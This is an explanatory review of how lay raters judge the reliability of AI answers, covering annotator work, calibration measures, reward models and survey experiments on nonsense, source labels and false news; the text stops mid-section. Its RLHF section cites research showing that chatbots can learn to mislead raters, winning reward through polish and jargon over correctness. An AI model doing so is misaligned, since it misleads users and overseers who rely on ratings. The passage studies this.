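# How non-expert raters judge the reliability of expert-sounding AI answers

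## Who rates AI answers, and what well-calibrated trust would be

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, answer questions on medicine, law, programming and most other subjects, and readers have to decide how much to believe them. Many of these readers are non-expert, or lay, raters, meaning that they judge an answer without the knowledge to check it. Specialists are also lay raters outside their own field, as when a cardiologist judges an answer about tax. Someone who believes a wrong answer may act on it. Developers also use ratings to compare models and train new ones, so a mistake that many raters share may affect people who never rated anything. Researchers study how closely lay raters' trust follows correctness when they have little to go on except how an answer is presented, such as how confident it sounds, how long it is and whom it cites.

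### The raters and their tasks

Ratings come from paid annotators, visitors to public voting sites and ordinary users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Users who press the button judge a single answer, usually in the middle of some other task. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a widely used voting site, ask their own questions, which tend to be about things they do not know, and pick the better of two models' answers. Paid annotators do both kinds of task and several more. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors of Outlier, a platform for AI training work, and of its competitors. Nearly all of them helped to train language models, for instance by writing prompts or evaluating the answers to other people's prompts. Some tasks involved checking answers for factual errors, bad grammar or violent content.

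These arrangements don't guarantee that the rater knows the subject. Contractors without specific expertise judged answers about medication doses and state laws from Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, sometimes with as little as three minutes per answer, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked, underpaid*. The guidelines for Gemini at first let contractors skip prompts they lacked the expertise to review. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that Google then reversed the rule and told contractors, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." In a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a Google spokesperson said that the ratings help the company measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its models.

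Developers had meanwhile begun to pay for expertise. Fortune (2024) found companies hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label certain data. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off at least 500 annotators. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) described the cut as the prelude to a planned tenfold increase in specialist "tutors". However, an unconfirmed report by Miller (2026), *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, says the company had stopped recruiting specialists by June 2026. The trend looks firmer elsewhere. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online data work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data, pays 30,000 contractors more than four million US dollars a day, according to The Star's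 *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Expertise costs several times as much as ordinary rating. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* puts Mercor's average at 111 dollars an hour, compared with 31 dollars for AI trainers in general and 12 to 25 dollars for simple tasks.

Chatbots trained on ordinary people's ratings were good at sounding clever but still too unreliable for much practical use, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an American magazine feature. Programming was an exception, because a computer can test whether code runs. No comparable test exists for a financial analysis or advertising copy, which is partly why AI companies now pay professionals to write detailed criteria for a good answer.

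It is hard to tell how far this has gone, because the figures count hires and wages, not the share of ratings that come from people qualified in the subject of the answer. A degree does not guarantee that a rater knows the subject. Google's "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate, but they typically included writers, teachers and people from creative fields, according to a Wired report summarised by Slashdot. Raters also need time to apply their expertise. A communications specialist told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that her client had slashed the time for each task, with no pay for work that ran over. Voting sites and thumb buttons accept ratings from anyone, regardless of expertise.

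### What a rater can see without checking

A lay rater who reads an answer about a drug interaction cannot check it against the pharmacology, which leaves only surface cues, the features visible without checking the content: length, tone, jargon, tidy lists and the number of citations. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one such feature. In a pair about the benefits of exercise, the plain version mentions healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version mentions "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". A reader who doesn't know physiology learns little more from the jargon version, but may well assume that someone knowledgeable wrote it. Vague answers can also seem better than they are, because broad claims are harder to refute.

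Relying on such cues is often reasonable. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and citations appear in 80% of the correct answers but only 40% of the wrong ones. Then 56 correct and 12 wrong answers have citations, so a reader who sees citations can reasonably raise their confidence from 70% to 82%, and a reader who sees none should lower it to 44%. The cue is useful only to the extent that it is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. If citations were equally common in both, confidence should stay at 70% with or without them.

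When people write, there is some reason to expect fluency and length to go with knowledge. A person usually has to know something about kidneys to write three fluent pages on them, and longer answers tend to be more comprehensive. A language model weakens this link because it can produce fluent technical prose just as easily whether the content is right or wrong. The habit of trusting long, fluent answers served people tolerably well with textbooks and doctors, but it may mislead them with AI answers, and they would get no signal that it had stopped working.

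Other raters could check an answer but do not. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) cite earlier work in which overloaded evaluators took shortcuts, missed subtle errors and approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. Psychologists measure the tendency to stop and think with the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. Its best-known problem asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is five cents, because with a ten-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

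Anyone who can add can find that mistake, so a wrong answer suggests that the person did not check it or is weak at arithmetic. But even a very reflective reader may check an answer on chemotherapy and have nothing to compare it with. A reader with a high CRT score might notice a contradiction or a suspiciously empty phrase, but would still lack the knowledge of oncology needed to judge the answer.

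### Calibration, discrimination and false positives

To measure whether trust is well placed, researchers usually ask raters for their confidence, meaning how probable they think it is that an answer is correct. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated rater gives 80% to each of 50 answers, about 40 of them will be correct.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin they take the distance between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average these distances, giving more weight to bins with more answers. In the notation of Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, with *N* answers in *M* bins:

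$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

An expected calibration error (ECE) of zero means perfect calibration. The formula ignores whether each distance is positive or negative, so a large ECE can come from too much trust, too little, or a mixture.

Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones; research on false news calls it discernment. Its common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve shows what happens as a rater lowers the bar for accepting answers: it plots the share of correct answers that get over the bar against the share of wrong answers that do. The area beneath it has a simpler meaning. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, and the AUC is the probability that the correct one has the higher confidence:

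$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i=1}^{N_{+}}\sum_{j=1}^{N_{-}}\Bigl[I(C_i>C_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}I(C_i=C_j)\Bigr]$$

Here *N*₊ and *N*₋ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, *C* is the rater's confidence, and *I* is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A tie counts as half. (The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts ties as 0, so a rater who gave every answer the same confidence would score 0 instead of the chance level of 0.5.) An AUC of 1 means that the rater gave every correct answer higher confidence than every wrong one.

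The false positive rate is easier to grasp. It is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as correct. Calculating it requires a rule for what counts as acceptance, and Wen and colleagues use confidence above 50%.

These measures can give very different results. For example, suppose three raters judge the same 100 answers, of which 70 are correct. Rater A gives every answer an 85% chance of being correct. Rater B gives 80% to each correct answer and 50% to each wrong one. Rater C gives every answer 70%.

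| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in correct answers | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 85% | 50% | 70% |
| Average confidence | 85% | 71% | 70% |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| False positive rate (above 50%) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Rater A is 15 points too trusting and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Rater B's average is off by only one point and B's discrimination is perfect, yet B has the worst ECE of the three because B is 20 points too cautious about the correct answers and 50 points too trusting about the wrong ones. Those errors nearly cancel in the average, but ECE adds them up (0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.29).

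Most people would still rather have B's help. Anyone who learned B's habits could read "80%" as "right" and "50%" as "wrong" and make no mistakes. A can learn to say 70% and become the same as C, but ratings that are all the same can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whatever number is used. B's false positive rate can also depend heavily on the acceptance rule. If 50% counted as acceptance, the rate would jump from 0 to 100%, even though B's ratings would be the same.

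Rater C's average trust is exactly right and the calibration error is zero, but C has 70% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer to the same question. When C has to choose the better one, that confidence is no help, and a small difference such as greater length or a reference to a medical journal can decide the choice. If C always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is the wrong one in 60 of 100 such pairs, C will choose correctly in only 40 of them.

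Steyvers and colleagues also compare people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own confidence, which researchers can work out from the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. Users do not normally see this number. The difference between the two levels of confidence is the calibration gap. In an illustration of the method, the model's confidence in its answer is 46% and the reader's is 95%. The experiments also found a clear gap. The paper computes the calibration gap by comparing people's calibration error with the model's, and compares their AUCs in the same way to get a discrimination gap.

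### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The choice put to rater C is a preference rating, the pick of the better of two answers to the same prompt. It is the usual raw material for training on human judgement. To turn many such choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers 1 and 2 have scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 is

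$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing. Trusting every answer more by the same amount also changes nothing. Rater A trusts everything too much and rater C has the right average, but neither would favor one answer over the other in a comparison, so their choices would look alike. Excessive average trust is a danger when someone relies on an answer or gives it a thumbs-up. Preference ratings depend on how well raters can tell reliable answers from unreliable ones, and on whatever decides their choice when they can't.

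A reward model extends the scores to answers that nobody has rated. It is usually a language model adapted to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it so that the differences between its scores make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because humans are too slow and expensive to score every answer. Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether human raters approve of it, and what score the reward model gives it. RLHF raises the score directly, but it raises correctness only to the extent that the score follows human approval and approval follows correctness.

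An example with invented numbers shows how training on ratings can favor wrong answers even when no rater is foolish. Suppose raters choose a right answer over a wrong one in the same style 60% of the time, and a polished answer over an equally correct plain one 75% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, correctness is then worth about 0.41 points and polish 1.10. If the two effects simply add, a polished wrong answer beats a plain right one by 0.69 points, and the reward model will predict that raters prefer it in two cases out of three. A chatbot can earn both rewards in training by giving polished, correct answers. But where the right answer is hard to find and polish is easy to add, adding polish is the quickest way to raise the score, and lay raters will then have to judge the resulting answers.

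## Survey experiments on meaningless statements and named experts

Years before ChatGPT appeared, psychologists were asking people to rate sentences with no definite meaning, which are the extreme case of polish without correctness. Their surveys measure how much credit readers give to wording, or to a famous-looking author, when there is nothing else in the text to judge. The results apply to AI indirectly, because the participants were not rating chatbot answers.

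### Random sentences and their ratings

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) used ten sentences from two websites that arrange impressive words at random within correct grammar. One site draws its vocabulary from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the bestselling author of *Quantum Healing*. The other uses a list of profound-sounding words compiled by its creator, Seb Pearce. A typical result is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events." The researchers call such sentences pseudo-profound bullshit, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean talk that aims to impress and has no concern for truth. Correct grammar makes "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" seem to be about something, whereas the same words in a jumbled order would be obvious nonsense.

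Participants read that the study was about how people experience the profound. They then rated ten sentences on a scale from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound), where 2 meant "somewhat" and 3 meant "fairly". Nobody warned them that the sentences might be meaningless. In a sample of 279 students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, the average rating was 2.6, and every sentence averaged above 2. About 27% of the students gave ratings that averaged above 3, and 18% gave ratings that averaged below 2.

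Four of the five options on this scale mean that a sentence has some profundity, and none means "this says nothing". Careless clicking can only push an average up from 1, and 35% of the students failed an attention check (although leaving them out changed little). A rating of 2.6 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people rate other sentences on the same scale. So Pennycook and colleagues gave 114 Americans, recruited online, a mixture of pseudo-profound sentences, dull truths such as "Newborn babies require constant attention", and motivational quotations such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". The dull truths averaged 1.44, and four in five of their ratings were a 1, so people were willing to use the bottom of the scale. The pseudo-profound sentences averaged 2.72, much closer to the quotations, at 3.05, than to the dull truths.

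Some of the empty sentences in that mixture were real tweets by Chopra, which the researchers chose for their vagueness. In an earlier sample of 187 people, the tweets scored slightly higher than the random sentences (2.77 against 2.46), and people who rated one set highly tended to rate the other highly too (correlation 0.88). The high ratings are therefore not limited to computer-generated text.

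The gap between quotations and empty sentences was wider when people saw only those two kinds. A fourth sample, of 232 people, gave the random sentences an average of 2.29 and the quotations 3.13. Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2019), in *Finding meaning in the clouds*, got almost the same averages from 201 Americans, 2.31 and 3.13. Readers generally give meaningful sentences more credit than empty ones, but they still give the empty ones a good deal.

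### Generous readers and undiscerning ones

People may rate nonsense highly because they rate every sentence highly, not because they struggle to tell nonsense from meaningful statements. To measure how well people could tell the difference, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for meaningless sentences from their average rating for quotations.

Some people give generous ratings to all kinds of statements. Those who rated the empty sentences highly tended to rate the quotations highly too, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.43 in the two samples that rated both. Among the 114 Americans, 22 found even the dull truths somewhat profound, and they also rated the empty sentences higher than the others did. Pennycook and colleagues compare this to a classroom demonstration from 1949, in which the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student the same personality sketch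 as if it were a personal result. He had put the sketch together from an astrology book, and even the most sceptical student accepted 8 of its 13 statements.

The tendency to stop and think also seemed to matter. Students who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) rated the empty sentences lower (a correlation of −0.33), as did students with larger vocabularies (−0.37). Religious students rated them higher (0.27). A low rating for nonsense could come from recognizing it as nonsense or from a general reluctance to call anything profound. Participants in some samples also rated quotations, which makes it possible to distinguish the two. The table gives the correlation between reflection and each kind of rating in those samples, where Pennycook and colleagues measured reflection with a battery of questions that, like the CRT, invite a tempting wrong answer.

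| Sample | Reflection and ratings of empty sentences | Reflection and ratings of quotations | Reflection and the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, 114 people | −0.33 | −0.12 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Pennycook and colleagues, 232 people | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Walker and colleagues, 201 people | −0.37 | −0.18 | 0.22 |
| Walker and colleagues, 200 people | −0.26 | −0.17 | 0.11 (not significant) |

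More reflective people gave the empty sentences lower ratings in all four samples. In three of the four they also rated the quotations lower, so part of their apparent skill is a tendency to give lower ratings in general. They were only slightly better at telling the two apart. The largest correlation between reflectiveness and this ability was 0.23, which leaves about 95% of the variation between people unexplained, and in two samples the relation could be chance. Familiarity with Chopra may have obscured the relation in one of those two samples. Among the 134 of its 232 people who did not know of him, the correlation rose from 0.10 to a statistically significant 0.19. Pennycook and colleagues describe the support for a detection skill as modest.

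Walker and colleagues proposed another cause, the tendency to see patterns where there are none. They showed people random sequences of coin flips and asked how random or predetermined each one looked. People who saw design in the coin flips also found more depth in the empty sentences (0.35), but the link with the quotations was weaker (0.17). Differences in analytic thinking did not explain the link.

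Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues have since pooled this literature in a meta-analysis, *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*. They confirmed that people who rate empty sentences highly tend to score lower on cognitive reflection, verbal intelligence and numerical ability, and tend to believe more in conspiracies, religion and the paranormal. The meta-analysis covered 46 experiments with more than 13,600 people, most of them in Canada and the United States, according to Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*. Of the cognitive measures, reflection had the strongest link. But people receptive to nonsense also gave higher ratings to motivational quotations and even to mundane statements, and Dolan counts the link with quotations among the most robust findings. This fits the table, since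 a good part of what the scale measures is how generously people rate statements in general.

Dolan (2025) reports in *Overconfidence in bullshit detection linked to cognitive blind spots and narcissistic traits* that the people who are worst at spotting empty statements often believe they are better at it than others. Anyone who chose raters by asking them how hard they are to fool would probably choose some who are easily fooled.

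### Who decides that a sentence is empty

In *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, Dalton (2016) objected that the researchers had decided in advance that a sentence was empty if a computer had assembled it at random, whatever its effect on readers. Dalton argued that a reader might still find such a sentence profound and gain some insight from it.

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016), in *It's still bullshit*, agreed that readers can find such sentences profound and said they had assumed so from the start. They define bullshit by how someone produced a sentence, not by how someone else interprets it. They also presented new evidence against the possibility that reflective people are more inclined to see depth in the sentences, which would have made a high rating a sign of careful reading.

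This disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word. *It's still bullshit* reports that "Perceptual reality transcends subtle truth" was among the highest-rated sentences, at 2.87. That sentence could well prompt an interesting thought, but the reader would have done the thinking and would be wrong to trust the source more because of it. Dalton's point also has less force for questions of reliability, because the safe dose of a drug doesn't depend on how the reader interprets the answer.

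But the objection does expose a weakness in the measure, because there are no objectively correct ratings of profundity. The researchers themselves decided that the random sentences were empty and that motivational quotations from the internet were meaningful. A reader who finds both kinds worthless and gives every sentence a 1 gets a discrimination score of zero, the same as a reader who gives every sentence a 5.

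### The same nonsense from a scientist and a guru

Participants in those surveys did not learn who had written the sentences. Outside the laboratory, a text usually has a source, and a lay reader may know more about the source than about the subject. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested how much the source matters when the text is meaningless. They gave 10,195 people in 24 countries two texts of 37 or 38 words from Pearce's generator. One text came with a photograph of a man in an old-fashioned suit, a chalkboard of equations and a caption presenting him as an authority in particle physics. The other came with a man in robes, a purple galaxy and a caption presenting him as a spiritual authority. The researchers varied which text went with which man so that differences between the texts would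 not favor either one.

Participants rated the credibility of each text from 1 to 7. The scientist's text scored higher than the guru's in every country, by 0.70 points on average (95% credible interval 0.60 to 0.79). The researchers had expected non-religious people to prefer the scientist and very religious people the guru, with no overall winner. The gap was 0.83 points when they compared only the first text each person saw, which makes it unlikely that participants were just guessing the study's purpose and playing along. About 76% of participants rated the scientist's text at or above the middle of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's.

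The scientist's lead over the guru was smaller among more religious participants. It shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of additional religiosity, so it was about 0.91 for someone one standard deviation less religious than average and 0.49 for someone one standard deviation more religious. Religious participants rated both men higher than non-religious participants did, but the difference was larger for the guru.

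Gullibility may not explain all of these ratings. The median rating was the exact middle of the scale, which people may choose when they can't tell. Hoogeveen and colleagues add that deferring to a competent group is often sensible when people can't evaluate a claim themselves, since scientists have been right about things that sound absurd at first, such as preventing a disease by injecting a virus. Participants also had nothing to gain from being accurate. Still, the texts were identical in quality, so the difference of 0.70 points comes entirely from the presentation of the source. The job title, the suit and the chalkboard always appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. No one rated the texts without a source, so the scientist may have raised ratings, the guru may have lowered them, or both. Because both texts were nonsense, the experiment measured average trust, not whether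 a scientist's name makes people worse at telling good claims from bad ones.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposes that, beyond deferring to experts, readers may value an obscure statement *because* they cannot understand it. He calls this the guru effect. As Brogden (2020) explains in *Are we more receptive to bullshit*, a reader who meets an obscure passage can conclude that the author had no good reason to write so badly, or assume that the thought was too deep for plain words. A reader who trusts the author finds the first conclusion hard to draw and so settles on the second, even without ever working out what the passage means. Admirers then spread the author's authority by repeating their admiration to one another.

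The Einstein effect is consistent with Sperber's claim that obscurity adds to the credit a trusted author gets, but does not test it. A test would need a clear and an obscure version of the same message, each from a trusted and an untrusted source, and Hoogeveen and colleagues used only obscure texts. People spent slightly longer on the scientist's text (a median of 28.3 seconds against 27.0), which gives Sperber slight support because they may have thought it deserved more effort, but they remembered its words no better.

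In her undergraduate thesis, supervised by Gordon Pennycook, Brogden compared pseudo-profound statements with and without a named source and found that naming the source had no direct effect on how profound people thought they were. A student project is weak evidence against an experiment with 10,000 participants, and profundity is not the same as credibility. But the result suggests that a name alone may have less effect than a name shown with a photograph and a blackboard.

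### Bad arguments with a human label

Experiments with nonsense texts can't test whether a source cue makes raters worse at telling sound texts from unsound ones, because nonsense has no sound version for comparison. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) used sound and unsound versions of comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as a hasty generalization or an appeal to tradition. Raters could in principle check every comment, because spotting a fallacy requires attention to the argument but no subject knowledge.

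The researchers randomly assigned 505 Americans to five groups. Four groups each read a different description of who wrote the comments they would rate: a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. The fifth group read nothing about the source. All the comments actually came from humans with AI assistance. After a short introduction to fallacies, each person rated 32 comments for logical accuracy on a five-point scale and later rated their trust in the commenter.

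| Label | Logical accuracy of fallacious comments | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Sound comments got about the same rating under every label, 3.84 on average. But the gap between the ratings of sound and unsound comments shrank from about 1.4 points without a label to about half a point with a human label. The human label therefore made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, an effect the Einstein experiment could not have detected.

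The "AI" label made hardly any difference compared with no label, but people were more lenient when they thought that a human had written the comment or led the work. Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas with some polish from a machine, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. The two lenient groups also finished sooner, in about 25 minutes compared with 28, which fits the idea that they relied on the label instead of doing some of the checking. Confidence was much the same under all four labels, and people were as sure of their ratings of fallacious comments as of sound ones, except that those who saw no label were slightly less sure about the fallacies.

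Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels made almost no difference to the models' ratings of logical accuracy, and the researchers conclude that this bias is mainly a human one. Gemini rated sound comments 1.24 points higher than fallacious ones, GPT-5.2 0.70 points and Claude 0.66, compared with 1.4 points for people who saw no label. The comparison is rough, since people and models may use a five-point scale differently, but it suggests that people who saw no label were at least as discerning as the models. The models were also more confident than the humans, averaging between 4.0 and 4.7 out of 5 against about 3.9.

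The human result is large for an experiment of this kind, but it comes from one sample of American online workers. Half the comments contained fallacies, probably more than people meet in ordinary reading. The labels also gave no useful information, whereas a real byline sometimes does. The experiment suggests that readers may be wary of an answer they know came from a chatbot, but less wary when a person passes it on as their own work with a little help.

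### Technical decoration

An answer can also sound authoritative without naming an expert, as the jargon version of the exercise answer in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did. Experiments on irrelevant technical material go back at least to Weisberg's work on neuroscience in 2008 and Eriksson's on mathematics in 2012. In their summary of this research, Hoogeveen and colleagues say that irrelevant neuroscience or a meaningless equation can make a claim seem better, but only to people with little training in the field. Adding a picture of a brain may not be enough, since replications of that effect have been weak. The restriction to non-experts matters more than the size of the effect, because it suggests that people rely on technical material when they don't know enough to see that it is irrelevant.

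Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar, in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, built a scale of nonsensical scientific statements and asked people how true they seemed. Rating truth is closer to judging an AI answer than rating profundity is. Across three studies with 1,948 people, those who were more receptive to scientific nonsense also tended to be more receptive to spiritual nonsense, and people receptive to either kind tended to believe more strongly in science. So belief in science does not protect people against text that imitates it, and may even make them a little more receptive, although a correlation can't show causation.

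### From one sentence to a long answer

A chatbot's answer could be easier or harder to judge than these texts. The longest nonsense text was 38 words. A 400-word answer gives the reader more chances to spot a contradiction, an irrelevant passage or a specific claim that is easy to look up. But it also has room for headings, citations and a reassuring tone, and it is more tiring to check. Ratings of single sentences cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

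The finding that reflective people give lower ratings to nonsense also can't be extended to wrong chatbot answers, because these usually contain a definite claim, such as that two drugs are safe to take together.

It is also more reasonable to assume that a text means something when it comes from a chatbot. Pennycook and colleagues concede that participants may have assumed that sentences in a psychology study were meant to convey something, which was never true of the random sentences in the survey. Most chatbot answers do mean something and many are correct, so a reader who gives them the benefit of the doubt will often be right. How often depends on the share of correct answers, so surveys made up entirely of nonsense can't be used to estimate it.

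The experiments do establish that surface cues can raise ratings independently of correctness. In ordinary answers, length and technical vocabulary may go with knowledge, so a high rating for a learned-sounding answer could reflect good judgement. Experiments that use random sentences, or the same nonsense under two different photographs, rule out that explanation. News headlines are somewhat more like AI answers because they make definite claims that researchers can check.

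## Studies of true and false news

Headlines make a better test than random sentences because someone can check whether they are true. In the usual experiment, participants judge about 20 headlines, half true and half false, often presented as Facebook posts. The false ones mostly come from fact-checking websites such as Snopes, and the true ones from mainstream news outlets. Participants either call each headline true or false, or rate its accuracy on a scale, commonly from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

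### Telling true from false, and believing in general

The simplest measure of discrimination in these experiments is belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones. This differs from general credulity, the tendency to believe headlines regardless of their content. Suppose a trusting reader accepts nine of ten true headlines and five of ten false ones, while a wary reader accepts five of the true ones and one of the false ones. Both accept 40 percentage points more of the true headlines than of the false, and both judge 14 of the 20 correctly. If the experiment used only false headlines, the trusting reader would seem five times as gullible, and researchers would not see that the wary reader rejected five true headlines.

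However, Altay and Pfänder warn in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* that subtraction mixes the ability to tell true from false with the general tendency to believe. If the wary reader became less strict but no better at telling true from false, they might accept about 74% of true headlines and 26% of false ones, and the gap would grow from 40 points to 48. (This assumes that how convincing headlines seem follows two equally wide bell curves, one for true headlines and one for false.) Many researchers therefore use signal detection theory, which separately estimates how far apart the two curves are and how convincing a headline must seem before the person accepts it.

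### How well people do

Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 people in 40 countries. Ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.60 for true headlines and 0.36 for false ones. Participants were slightly too sceptical overall, rating true headlines 0.40 below full belief and false ones 0.36 above complete disbelief. In the 22 articles with data on individuals, 80% of people rated true headlines higher on average than false ones, and 12% did the reverse.

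Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, analysed 256,337 true-or-false judgements of headlines by 11,561 Americans. The participants were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about equally well on true and false headlines, so this analysis found no general lean towards scepticism.

These figures depend on which headlines the researchers picked. A story that reaches a fact-checking site may be easier to recognize as false than an ordinary mistaken report. Three American projects, with 10,170 participants, instead collected headlines automatically as news outlets published them. Pfänder and Altay report that people in these projects were worse at telling true from false and tended to believe too much. Being asked about accuracy may also have made participants more careful than they are when scrolling. Researchers have tried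 accuracy prompts as a remedy based on this idea.

Sultan and colleagues found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were considerably better at telling true headlines from false ones than people recruited through Lucid, a survey platform. Formal education made no clear difference to this ability, although more educated participants were slightly more likely to call a headline true, whether or not it was.

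### Who believes false headlines

In the previous section's surveys, some people found depth in sentences a computer had assembled at random. In *Who falls for fake news?*, Pennycook and Rand tested whether people who do this also believe false news, using three online surveys with 402, 402 and 802 participants.

The first survey showed participants six false headlines and no true ones. It also measured overclaiming, the tendency to claim knowledge one can't have. Participants rated their familiarity with 30 historical names and scientific topics, six of which the researchers had invented, and on average they claimed some familiarity with 38% of the invented ones. People who believed the false headlines more also tended to overclaim, to find the random sentences profound and to score lower on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT). The researchers used factor analysis to look for shared traits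 behind these measures and found one. Overclaiming was most closely tied to it (a loading of 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match), followed by belief in false headlines (0.58), the CRT (−0.55) and the random sentences (0.51).

That survey used only false headlines, so it could not distinguish people who believe false news from people who believe all news. The later surveys added true headlines, as well as motivational quotations alongside the random sentences. The table gives the correlations when each headline counts as either accepted or rejected.

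| Measure and sample | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentences, 402 people | 0.21 | 0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 |
| Random sentences, 802 people | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Quotations, 402 people | 0.24 | 0.08 (not significant) | −0.13 |
| Quotations, 802 people | 0.16 | 0.16 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| CRT, 402 people | −0.21 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.21 |

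People who found random sentences profound were somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In the larger sample, people who liked quotations tended to believe both true and false news more, so generosity towards lofty statements did not fully explain the result. The smaller sample is less clear on this. All of these links are weak. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the differences between people, so a test with random sentences would be a poor way to identify individual raters who believe false claims.

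Familiarity had a much larger effect. On the four-point scale, participants in the second survey gave headlines they had seen before an average of 2.96 and new ones 2.15, and the third survey found almost the same gap. This is partly reasonable, because true stories circulate widely. But Pennycook and Rand cite an earlier experiment in which seeing a false headline once made people more likely to believe it later. Only 5% of participants at first believed that Donald Trump would ban television shows promoting "gay activity", and one earlier exposure doubled that share. In the surveys, familiarity raised reflective people's ratings as much as anyone's. Sultan and colleagues found the same general pattern in six studies, where familiar headlines seemed truer whether or not they were, and familiarity didn't clearly change how well people told true headlines from false ones.

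In the second survey, hiding the website's name from half of the participants made no difference to their ratings, which is surprising given the experiments on scientists and gurus. In larger reviews, Sultan and colleagues found that participants were better at telling true news from false when studies displayed a source, but Pfänder and Altay found no significant difference. A web address in small print may influence ratings less than a photograph of a physicist, and many participants probably did not know whether to trust the site.

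### Lazy thinking or partisanship

Two explanations of why people believe false political news make opposite predictions about reflective people. The first is that people believe false stories because they don't stop to think, so those who score high on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) should be better at spotting them. The second is that people use their reasoning to defend their own side. A reflective Republican would then be more likely than a less reflective one to believe a false story that flatters Republicans, because they would find cleverer reasons to accept it.

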